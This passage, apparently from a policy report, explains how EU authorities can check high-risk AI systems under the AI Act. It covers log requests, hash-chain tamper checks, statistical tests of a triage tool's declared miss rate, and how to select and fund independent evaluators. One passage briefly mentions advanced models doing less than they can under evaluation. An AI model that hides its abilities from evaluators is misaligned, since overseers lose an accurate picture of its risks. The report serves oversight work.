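An authority will usually take the figure it checks from the instructions for use, where Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used. Article 13 requires the instructions to include any known circumstances that affect accuracy and, when appropriate, results for specific groups of people. The technical file should contain the evidence for the declared figure, including test logs and an explanation of why the metrics suit the system. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, so their files may be less detailed.

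All of that describes the system before its sale. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing performance data for as long as the system is in use, following a plan in the technical file. Providers may have trouble getting this data, because deployers hold the best of it and have to inform providers only "where relevant". The duty also does not cover sensitive operational data from police forces.

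The amendment also dropped a compulsory template for the monitoring plan. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* presents this as flexibility for providers and gives 2 September 2027 as the deadline for Commission guidance with a voluntary template. If providers choose their own measures, an authority will find it harder to compare different vendors' tools.

Article 73 produces a different kind of evidence. The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest date depends on the incident:

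| Incident | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
| --- | --- |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The company may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) provides a draft form for these reports, but it predates the postponement, so it gives August 2026 as the start date.

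Article 73 also protects evidence. While investigating an incident, the provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes. A provider that installs a fix the day after a death without telling them would breach this rule, even if the fix worked.

Regulators can't calculate an error rate from incident reports. Ten reports could come from ten thousand uses or ten million, and the reports include only failures that somebody noticed and connected with the software.

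### Writing the request

Suppose a city's emergency call centre starts using a new triage tool in early 2028. The software transcribes each call, scores its urgency and suggests a priority, and a dispatcher then decides. Annex III covers such tools. The vendor declares a 5% miss rate in its instructions for use, meaning that the tool rates one in twenty urgent calls as non-urgent. After complaints about late ambulances, the market surveillance authority opens a case and writes to the vendor and the call centre.

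| Part of the request | Example | Problem it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System version | Version 4.2, with its model, settings and alert threshold | The records describe a different version |
| Period | Every call from 1 March to 31 August 2028 | The company picks its best weeks |
| Fields | Sequence number, time, score, suggested priority, dispatcher's decision | The log shows that a call arrived but not how the tool rated it |
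| Linking identifier | A code for each call that also appears in ambulance and hospital files | Nobody can match ratings with outcomes |
| Format | A machine-readable file with a description of each field | The authority receives 10,000 pages of scans |
| Retention | Keep all records from 1 March until the case closes | Routine deletion continues during the case |

The linking identifier is the easiest part of a log to forget and probably the most important, because without it a regulator can see what the tool did but not whether the tool was right.

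A national authority may have no power to order that logs be kept, so it should demand a copy of the oldest records at once. If the call centre deletes entries after exactly six months and the authority sends a request on 1 September with a four-week deadline, most of the entries from March could be deleted before the call centre responds.

Recordings of emergency calls contain health details and home addresses, and the authority may ask only for what is strictly necessary. It can have the call centre replace names with codes and keep the key that links the two. It can collect the scores for all calls but request recordings for only a sample, and listen to those at the centre.

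Data on ethnicity or disability are harder to obtain. The authority needs them to find out whether the tool works worse for some groups, but the tool probably doesn't log them. The amended Act lets providers and deployers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must not share the data with other parties, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The authority may therefore find a report on bias without the data behind it. A provider may also cite the ban on sharing to refuse the authority access, although the ban doesn't seem to be aimed at regulators.

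### What one record can show

The ISO/IEC draft suggests that a log entry can include a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data themselves and a severity label. An invented entry for the triage tool might look like this:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Sequence number | 48213 |
| Time | 14 March 2028, 02:17:09, UTC+1 |
| Source | Triage server 2 |
| Event | Priority suggested |
| Severity | Normal |
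| Call code | C-70318 |
| Version | Tool 4.2.1, model 9, alert threshold 0.60 |
| Input | Reference to the stored transcript |
| Output | Urgency score 0.57, priority 3 (non-urgent) |
| Dispatcher | D-19 kept priority 3 at 02:17:41 |

The score fell just short of the threshold, so the tool suggested the lowest priority. A dispatcher accepted this 32 seconds later. The authority uses the call code to find the hospital file, which records that the caller arrived by taxi at 03:40 with a heart attack. The tool missed an urgent call, and the dispatcher did not catch the mistake.

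The entry doesn't explain why the score was 0.57. The software may have transcribed the caller wrongly, in which case the stored transcript will differ from the recording, or the model may have scored a correct transcript too low. The authority also can't tell whether the dispatcher spent the 32 seconds thinking about the case or was busy with another one. If the call centre has kept the transcript and the vendor has kept model 9, the authority can ask for a rerun. It could then see whether a threshold of 0.50 would have flagged the call, and how many more false alarms that threshold would have caused.

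### Missing records

Sequence numbers are the quickest check for missing records. If entry 48213 comes straight before 48217, three entries are missing. But a company that numbers its entries when it exports them will produce an unbroken sequence even from an incomplete log, so the authority also needs a count of the entries from another source.

Suppose the telephone system shows 61,240 emergency calls in March and the triage log has 60,310 entries. The call centre explains that the tool was down for a night, during which staff handled 700 calls by hand. That leaves 230 calls unaccounted for. The vendor charges per call, and its invoice for March is for 60,540 calls, 230 more than the log contains. So the tool processed those calls, but their records are missing from the log.

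A gap of 230 in 60,000 can matter because urgent calls are rare and missed ones are rarer. If 5% of the calls were urgent, March had about 3,000 urgent calls, and a tool that missed 8% of them would have missed 240. Someone could bring that rate down to 5% by deleting only about 95 of those entries. The authority should therefore find out which calls are missing before it calculates anything. The telephone system's list of calls will identify them, and the hospital files may show what happened to the callers.

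### Altered records

A log can be complete and still contain false entries. A hash chain is a common way to detect changes. The software calculates a short fingerprint for each record from its contents and the previous record's fingerprint, so changing one record alters every fingerprint after it.

In a toy version, the starting fingerprint is 30. Each record's fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the priority that the tool suggested and dividing by 97. Suppose someone then hides a missed call by changing record 2 from priority 3 (non-urgent) to priority 1 (most urgent).

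| Record | Original priority | Original fingerprint | Priority after the change | Recalculated fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 3 | 25 | 1 | 23 |
| 3 | 2 | 80 | 2 | 66 |

An inspector who recalculates the chain gets 66 at the end instead of 80 and can trace the first mismatch to record 2. Removing a record from the middle also causes a mismatch. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are so long that nobody knows a practical way to alter a record without changing its fingerprint.

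Whoever holds the whole log can change a record and recalculate everything after it, so the check works only if someone else already has a fingerprint from before the change. The vendor could send one to the call centre every night, or to a timestamping service. An authority can also ask for the latest fingerprint in its first letter, which at least makes any later change to the existing records detectable. A hash chain protects only what the software wrote down, so it can't reveal that an event was recorded wrongly or not at all.

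Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains or any other method of protecting logs from tampering. Under the ISO/IEC draft, logging can include integrity checks, and organisations must identify what protection their logs need. An authority will therefore come across logs with no protection. It can still compare them with backups, the deployer's copy, and the storage system's record of who opened or changed the files.

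### Which version made the records

The authority also has to confirm that the logged system is the one described in the technical file. The file must give the system's version and describe the changes the provider has made over its lifetime. If the log records version 4.2.1 and the test report covers version 4.0, the declared performance figure was measured on a different version from the one logged.

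A matching version number does not prove that the system in use is the one the vendor tested. A vendor that builds on another company's model may log only the model's commercial name, which can stay the same through an update. Someone at the call centre may also have raised the alert threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 without changing the software, and that alone could raise the miss rate from 5% to 8%. The log should therefore record the exact model and the settings. If the vendor holds the model file, the authority can confirm whether it is the one tested by comparing the two files' fingerprints.

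Version records date each change of model, so they can also help show whether an older tool has lost its exemption from the Act. However, an exempt vendor had no duty to keep these records.

### Checking the declared miss rate

Once the authority has a log it trusts, it can test the vendor's 5% figure. The authority itself draws a random sample of 400 calls from those that hospital records later confirmed as urgent. The tool had rated 32 of them as non-urgent, a miss rate of 8%.

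Another 400 calls would have given a slightly different result, so the authority needs a range. The 95% Wilson interval is a standard choice. In the formula, p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.08 and n = 400, the Wilson interval is 0.084 ± 0.027, or about 5.7% to 11.1%. If the authority repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler textbook interval works badly for rare errors. If a tool missed none of 50 urgent calls, the textbook interval would be 0% to 0%, as if the tool were perfect, whereas the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 7.1%.

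The declared miss rate of 5% lies below the interval, so it is doubtful that the tool performs that well at this call centre. A tool with a true miss rate of 5% would miss 32 or more calls in a sample of 400 only about 0.7% of the time.

The vendor may have honestly reported the result of a test that was too small. Suppose its test covered 200 urgent calls and the tool missed 10. The vendor's 5% then has an interval from 2.7% to 9.0%, and the difference between 10 in 200 and 32 in 400 could easily be due to chance. An authority should always ask how many cases a declared figure is based on, because it can't learn this from a percentage in the instructions for use.

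A larger sample narrows the range only slowly. Four times as many calls, with the same 8% miss rate, would give an interval of 6.8% to 9.4%, about half as wide. The larger sample might be worth paying for if the vendor disputes the result.

### Comparing two groups

Finding a gap between groups takes more cases than checking a single figure. Suppose the authority suspects that the tool misses 5% of urgent calls from native speakers and 10% from other callers. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, and it accepts a 5% risk of announcing a gap when there is none. The approximate number of confirmed urgent calls it needs in each group is:

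(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With only 100 cases in each group, the authority would find the gap about a quarter of the time. To detect a smaller gap, such as 5% versus 7%, the authority would need about 2,200 cases in each group.

Logs kept for the six-month retention period may not contain enough calls to reach these numbers. A call centre that takes 5,000 calls a month has 30,000 in its log after six months. If 5% are urgent and a tenth of those come from people who aren't native speakers, the log contains 150 urgent calls from that group. The much larger number of calls from native speakers helps a little, but even with an unlimited number of them, the authority would need about 280 from the smaller group. It would have to combine logs from several call centres, or wait for new calls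 and make sure that nobody deletes the old ones.

When the groups are small, finding no significant gap is weak evidence of fairness. The authority should report the confidence interval for the gap, so that readers can see how large a gap is consistent with the data. It should also decide in advance which groups to compare, because ten independent comparisons at the 5% significance level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" gap even if the tool treats all groups alike.

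### How correct arithmetic can still mislead

The calculation above assumes that hospital records identify every urgent call. They probably don't, and the calls they miss are most likely to be those the tool wrongly rated as non-urgent. If the tool rates a call as urgent, an ambulance goes out and someone records what was wrong. If it rates the call as non-urgent, the caller may go to a family doctor, recover alone or die at home, and no record may ever link the outcome to the call.

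Suppose that for every 400 confirmed urgent calls there are another 100 that the tool rated non-urgent and whose outcomes are unknown. If none of those 100 were urgent, the tool's miss rate stays at 8% (32 of 400 urgent calls). If 20 were urgent, the rate is 12.4% (52 of 420), and if all were, it is 26.4% (132 of 500). An authority that can't find the outcomes can at least publish this range.

The authority could do better by taking a random sample of the calls that the tool rated non-urgent and finding out what happened to the callers. This is expensive because so few of those calls are urgent. If the tool rated 50,000 calls non-urgent in March and 240 of them were in fact urgent, following up 1,000 callers would find about five of these misses. Few authorities will want to pay for that in a routine check, but it may be justified when people have died.

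A figure that was accurate in the vendor's tests can also be wrong for a different population. Suppose the tool misses 4% of urgent calls from native speakers and 14% from other callers. If 10% of the vendor's test calls came from the second group, the overall miss rate was 5%. In a city where that group makes 40% of the calls, the same tool misses 8%, and the authority would find no fault in the code to explain the increase. The vendor may still be in breach, since it must disclose known or foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy. The authority can check whether the change in population explains the difference by comparing the miss rate within each group with the test report, provided that the report has the same breakdown.

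The choice of metric gives a provider the most room to make its tool look good without saying anything false. If 5% of calls are urgent, a tool that rates every call as non-urgent is right 95% of the time. A useful tool that catches 92% of urgent calls and raises a false alarm on 10% of the rest is right only about 90% of the time. Conversely, a tool that rates every call as urgent has a miss rate of zero even though it is useless.

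Real systems involve the same trade-off. In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, Blomberg and colleagues (2019) ran software over recordings of 108,607 calls to Copenhagen's emergency service, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The software missed about 16% of the arrests, compared with about 27% for the dispatchers, but it raised roughly 2,900 false alarms, compared with their 1,300. A vendor could truthfully advertise the lower miss rate and leave out the false alarms. The study also gives a reason to ask how well people did without the tool, since a miss rate of 8% may be a large improvement or a step back, depending on how many cases they missed.

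Performance figures depend on definitions as much as on formulas. A vendor may count a call as missed only if the dispatcher also failed to correct the tool's rating. If dispatchers had caught half of the 32 misses, the vendor could report a miss rate of 4%, but that rate would be for the tool and the dispatcher together. "Urgent" may refer to the hospital's diagnosis or to the priority the dispatcher chose at the time. A tool trained to imitate dispatchers will look better by the second definition.

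The technical file must explain why the provider's metrics are appropriate, and the authority can challenge that explanation. The authority should still ask for the raw counts for each group: urgent calls caught, urgent calls missed, false alarms, and calls correctly rated as non-urgent. It can then calculate whatever metric it considers right.

### Audits based on records

Dutch auditors did this kind of work before the AI Act existed. In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which can examine the records of ministries and agencies, published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*. The audit checked each algorithm against basic requirements for governance, data and models, privacy, and IT controls such as limits on who may access the system. Three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements.

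The failures mostly concerned what the organisations could show about their systems. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime will happen. The National Office for Identity Data used an outside supplier's algorithm to assess passport photographs and could not verify whether the assessments were correct. Both the office and the migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The problem of split custody therefore also arose in public bodies that had every reason to cooperate.

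The audit mostly tested whether the organisations had their algorithms under control, not how often the algorithms were wrong, so an organisation could pass with a tool that had a high error rate. The approach still suits a first inspection because it needs little personal data and shows whether the records needed for a statistical check exist.

In a later, broad survey by the same court, published in October 2024, government organisations reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these appeared in the public register of algorithms. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. Since the court relied on what they reported, the true number of systems may be higher.

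An investigation of DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, came closer to the statistical checks above. From 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk profile to choose which students to inspect for falsely claiming to live away from their parents, which brought a higher grant. The profile used age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. Neither the profile nor DUO's files included ethnic origin, so nobody could test for ethnic bias from those files alone.

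The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit, commissioned by DUO, solved this in 2024 with the help of the national statistics office. The office matched DUO's records of more than 300,000 students with its own data on origin and returned only group totals, so the researchers never saw any individual's background. The totals showed that the profile had selected students with a non-European migration background for inspection more often than others. Market surveillance authorities could use the same method for a hiring or triage tool if the logs contain an identifier that the statistics office can match.

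## Choosing and paying independent evaluators

Few authorities employ people who can test an AI system, so many will need outside evaluators, as DUO did. An authority has to check that an evaluator has the right skills, doesn't depend on the company under investigation and can keep its secrets. It also has to decide who pays.

The most detailed EU rules on choosing and paying independent evaluators cover experts the Commission can appoint to evaluate general-purpose models. Articles 3 and 4 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 set out whom it may appoint and how.

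### Three routes to an expert

Under Article 4, the European Commission can find an expert in three ways:

- It can publish a call for expressions of interest that states the selection criteria. It may draw up a standing list from the replies and later pick experts from the list without another selection procedure.
- It can directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel.
- It can buy the work through public procurement under the EU's Financial Regulation.

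The panel should be the quickest source of evaluators, since the Commission has already vetted its members. But members serve as individuals, and most have other jobs. Evaluating an advanced model may take a team of engineers several weeks and a lot of computing power, which one member can't supply alone. Panel members are probably more useful for designing tests or checking someone else's results. Procurement can bring in whole organisations, but a new tender takes months. A standing list of organisations could offer both speed and capacity if the Commission draws it up before it needs an evaluation.

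### The independence test

Article 68(2) of the Act requires experts to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This includes competitors of the company under investigation, which makes sense because a rival could gain from a bad result. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, Article 3 of the implementing regulation tells it to take into account:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
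- contracts with the provider under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months;
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission.

None of these disqualifies an expert automatically. The Commission could accept someone who did a small job for a different provider eleven months ago, or take into account a large job that someone did more than a year ago. It needs this discretion because, on a literal reading, anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider. The regulation doesn't explain how an earlier appointment by the Commission affects an expert's independence from providers. An earlier appointment may count in the expert's favour, as a sign that the Commission has checked them before.

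Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. However, Articles 3 and 4 set no waiting period afterwards and, unlike the rules for a provider's outside advisers, don't require experts to report a later job with a provider. An expert could finish testing a model in June and start work for its developer in July. The expert would still have to keep the Commission's secrets, but the hope of such a job could affect the evaluation.

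### Security, objections and termination

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has, or has access to, suitable information security protocols. The access option helps academics, who could work in another organisation's secure facility. Experts must maintain this protection throughout the appointment. They also take on the confidentiality duties in Article 78 of the AI Act and the duty of professional secrecy that binds EU officials.

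The provider can send the Commission reasoned observations if it thinks an expert lacks the necessary expertise, independence or ability to work accurately and objectively. It has no veto, and the regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. The Commission may end an appointment in three situations:

- A material change of circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence.
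- The expert fails to protect confidential information.
- The provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria.

This high standard of proof stops providers from delaying a test with weak complaints. But the list seems to leave a gap. If an expert hides a consulting contract that predates the appointment, and the Commission discovers this on its own, neither the first nor the third situation clearly applies, because nothing has changed since the appointment and no provider has objected. The Commission would be wise to give itself a right of termination in every contract. The regulation also doesn't say whether the Commission can still use results from an expert whose appointment it has ended, and a provider facing a fine would probably raise that question.

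### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 for a renewable two-year term (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel held its first in-person meeting on 23 November (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). It sends alerts about models, helps develop evaluation methods and advises on which models have systemic risk. It also supports market surveillance authorities at their request, and under Article 69 the EU may charge the member state for this support.

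The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) bars panel members from working for, or having a contract with, any provider of an AI system or general-purpose model. They must declare jobs, consultancy, advisory roles and research funding from the past five years, along with current investments and relevant interests of close family. The Commission publishes these declarations.

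At least four-fifths of the members should come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. This limits how many people the European Commission can recruit from the US and the UK, where many of the most experienced testers of advanced models work. On the Commission's list, 11 of the 60 members come from outside the EU and those three countries, one short of the maximum.

The Commission pays members only when they act as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. Otherwise, it covers only their expenses. On these terms, someone with a full-time university post may be able to give a few days of advice, but probably not carry out a long evaluation.

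### Contractors and public laboratories

For larger jobs the AI Office has hired contractors. In 2025 it put out a tender worth €9,080,000 for technical assistance on AI safety, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported. According to the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the contractors help the AI Office monitor compliance and assess the risks of general-purpose models. Five of the six lots each cover one type of risk:

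- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control over AI;
- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination.

The sixth lot is for software to run evaluations. The lots average about €1.5 million each, which is not much for work that has to keep up with several new models a year.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the CBRN lot. It will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its partners include SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio, and SecureBio (2026) had already won a contract from CAISI for similar tests. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks. It had helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, so it may be slow to notice the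 Code's gaps, although that work is not a tie to a provider.

Woollacott (2026) reported in November, in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, that a further consortium, led by the consultancy Capgemini, will assess AI safety and cyber risk. It is unclear whether this is the cyber lot of the 2025 tender or part of the push for more evaluation capacity that Virkkunen announced in July. Capgemini has a commercial partnership with the French model developer Mistral. The Commission would have to take that into account before appointing Capgemini to evaluate a model under Article 92, even if another company had made the model.

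National authorities should get help from the "Union AI testing support structures" that the Commission must designate under Article 84 of the AI Act. Under the EU's general market surveillance law, such facilities test products at an authority's request and develop new methods of analysis. Under the AI Act, they also give technical and scientific advice. One shared laboratory makes more sense than 27 small ones, especially for countries that have barely set up an authority. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any yet.

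Some EU bodies already test models themselves. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside US and European ones, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Open-weight models are ones anyone can download.

### Experts and costs in cases about AI systems

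When the AI Office supervises an AI system rather than a model, *Article 75a* lets it appoint independent external experts and auditors, and borrow specialists from national authorities that agree to lend them. The article doesn't define "independent". The AI Office could reasonably apply the factors in the implementing regulation, though that regulation covers only evaluations of models.

Article 75a also lets the AI Office recover the full cost of its work on a breach, including staff and technical resources, from the company responsible. National authorities can do the same if their own law allows it. For example, if the AI Office pays an expert €200,000 to test a hiring tool and the tool breaks the rules, the AI Office can bill the provider. If the tool complies, the AI Office bears the cost.

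This is fair to companies that follow the law, but it gives the authority a financial reason to find a breach and may discourage it from commissioning expensive tests that might find nothing. The authority should at least pay the expert the same fee whatever the result, so that the expert doesn't also have a financial reason to find a breach.

The Act as adopted in 2024 has no such rule for evaluations of general-purpose models, so the EU appears to pay for them from its own budget even when they uncover a breach.

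### Scoring the evaluators that providers hire

Model providers also hire outside evaluators. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Providers that sign its safety chapter promise to have independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk. They are exempt if the model is similar to another whose safety they have already established, or if they searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still found no qualified evaluator.

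The AI Office wants to score these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office presented a proposal to 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published its report in October. A qualified evaluator should know the type of risk in question and have the skills to test for it, and an independent one should be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

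The feedback was broadly positive, but participants asked for clarification of the scoring and commented on the criteria for financial and managerial independence. These criteria are the hardest to score, because any evaluator that a provider hires has some financial tie to it. The AI Office would have to decide how much income from one client is too much, and whether great skill can make up for weak independence. Separate minimum scores for skill and independence would be safer than a combined total, because a skilled evaluator that could lose the provider's business may be best able to make a weak test look thorough. The AI Office has said its views may change.

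The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) stated that the workshop would not cover the requirements for the Scientific Panel or for experts whom the Commission appoints. A high score will therefore not make anyone eligible for an appointment under Article 92. The criteria for expertise should be fairly easy to reuse for such appointments, because testing hacking ability takes the same skills whoever orders the test. An authority could also ask the questions about management and money, covering every provider rather than only the one paying.

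The two systems may also compete for the same evaluators. A contract to work for a provider under the Code counts against an evaluator under Article 3 for at least the next 12 months. If ten organisations can test a model's hacking skills and six of them take paid work from providers this year, the Commission has only four without a recent contract to explain. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build 'network of evaluators'* that the AI Office's contacts among evaluators might become a shortlist from which both the companies and the Commission could hire. Under the rules adopted since, an evaluator on such a list would often have to choose between working for the companies and working for the Commission.

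### Who chooses and who pays

Regulators in other fields have tried several ways of dividing these decisions.

| Arrangement | Example | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public appointment | Model evaluations under Article 92 | Commission | EU budget | Limited public money |
| Regulator's choice, firm's money | Skilled person reviews (UK) | Regulator chooses, or approves the firm's choice | Firm | Reviewer may want other work from the firm |
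| Private appointment | Platform audits under the DSA; evaluations under the Code of Practice | Firm | Firm | Evaluator depends on the firm for repeat work |

Skilled person reviews come from UK financial regulation. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority can require a report on a bank or other firm from an outside specialist. The regulator sets the questions and either appoints the specialist or approves the firm's nominee. The firm pays in both cases. If the firm hires the specialist, the contract must allow the specialist to speak directly to the regulator. Ofcom has a similar power to commission expert reports, so a platform could already have to pay for one on its recommender algorithm.

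When the firm under review pays the reviewer, the regulator saves money and still controls the questions. But many specialists are consultancies that also sell services to the firms they review, which creates a conflict of interest. This conflict is worse when the firm nominates the reviewer, because a reviewer known for being severe may not be nominated again.

Under Article 37 of the DSA, very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and they choose the auditor. Several rules are meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor's main incentive to please the platform remains,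 because a platform can still replace an auditor it dislikes the following year.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this incentive comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to a treatment group, for which they made four changes:

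- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers measured some of the same emissions again, soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Across pollutants, about 29% of readings in the control group falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Plants in the treatment group also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the dirtiest plants making most of the cuts.

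Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly about the plants in the treatment group, so the difference can't be due only to better auditors. But the experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of the changes together.

An AI evaluator that wants repeat work surely has the same incentive to please its client, but the effect is probably smaller. The auditors in Gujarat faced little risk of exposure, and a false reading could save a plant from buying expensive equipment. AI evaluators publish more of their work and depend more on their reputation among researchers.

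The remedy transfers best to ordinary high-risk systems. Many firms could measure the error rate of a hiring tool, so an authority could assign them at random and have a second firm repeat a sample of the tests. For advanced models, random assignment achieves little if only three organisations can do the work. Repeat tests are also harder to interpret than a second measurement of a chimney's emissions. Two competent teams may get different results from the same model because one is better at drawing out its abilities, so a discrepancy would be weak evidence of dishonesty.

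Even so, the experiment is a good reason for the authority to choose and pay the evaluator. Companies can still cover the cost through a general levy, so that no fee is tied to a particular finding. The EU already charges very large platforms an annual supervision fee under the DSA, but the AI Act contains no equivalent for model providers.

In the US, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund their work. It argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they select. This overlooks CAISI's evaluations but accurately describes much of the private market. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, likewise asks who audits the auditors under the White House's AI accord. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter accreditation,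 but that doesn't invalidate her question.

### Writing the commission

Once an authority has found an evaluator, it must specify exactly what work it wants done. The implementing regulation leaves most of these details to the Commission, and the AI Act gives national authorities even less guidance. The table shows terms a national authority might agree with an evaluator for the emergency-call triage tool.

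| Term | Example | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Does the tool miss urgent calls from non-native speakers more often than those from native speakers? | No test can answer "Is the tool safe?" |
| Scope | Version 4.2.1, model 9, threshold 0.60, with both groups defined in advance | The evaluator can't go looking for the most striking comparison |
| Access | A test copy with the same settings, and an engineer from the vendor to answer questions | Poor access could hide a real problem |
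| Security | Recordings stay at the call centre, and the evaluator deletes its notes once the case and any appeals end | Calls contain health details |
| Deadline | First results after 6 weeks and a final report after 12, not counting delays by the vendor | The vendor gains nothing by stalling |
| Fee | A fixed sum from the authority, due on delivery of the report | The finding doesn't affect the pay |
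| Publication | The authority publishes the report within three months of closing the case, without personal data or trade secrets | Other experts can check the work |
| Dissent | The evaluator decides the wording, and anyone on its team who disagrees can add a separate opinion | Readers can see where the experts differ |

The question the authority asks deserves the most care, because a narrow question can lead to an accurate report that misses the main harm. If the authority asks only about non-native speakers, nobody may notice that the tool fails just as often with elderly callers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that poorly designed assessments could ignore the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. An authority can reduce this risk by talking to dispatchers, patients' groups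 and the equality body before settling the question.

Companies are more likely to resist publication than any other term. In 2014 the FCA commissioned a skilled person review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. It received the report in 2016 but published only summaries. A parliamentary committee published the full text in February 2018, against the FCA's wishes. If an authority agrees the rules for publication at the start, it can't later withhold a report merely because it is embarrassing.

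EU evaluators will need such a clause too, because Articles 3 and 4 require them to keep secrets and give them no right to publish. The vendor should see a draft to correct errors and point out trade secrets, but it should not be able to delete anything on its own, as OpenAI could in the Hugging Face inquiry.

Dissenting views are easier to preserve when more than one team does the evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations, asks AI companies in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) to admit several evaluators and let them report how their conclusions differ. The letter concerns evaluators who work inside companies by agreement, but an authority could adopt the same practice. Hiring two teams costs more, so it makes most sense for a test that could lead to a ban or a large fine.

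### Experts with ties to AI companies

The people best able to test advanced models often have ties to the companies that build them. Few people have had the chance to learn how these models work except by building them or by testing them with the developer's permission. A rule that excluded everyone who had done either would leave many evaluations to people who might not notice when a model does less than it can.

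Some members of the Scientific Panel have close connections of this kind. Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn is a founder of Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before release. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, the AI Office's contractor. These connections don't break the panel's rules, which concern members' own current jobs and contracts. But under Article 3 the Commission must look at personnel and at contracts over at least a year, so it would have to examine some links again before appointing a member to evaluate a model.

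Money can also reach evaluators without a contract. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the non-profit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. A donor whose wealth consists of Anthropic shares may lose money if an evaluator finds a serious fault in the company's models. Article 3 mentions shared resources and contracts with providers, and a private gift from a provider's employee is arguably neither. But the Commission can still consider such donations, because the Act requires independence in general and the list in Article 3 isn't presented as complete.

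In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many evaluators belong to a network of AI companies, effective altruist charities and staff who move between them. His second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence. He objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also thinks the standard cannot deal with evaluators who soften their findings to keep access to future models.

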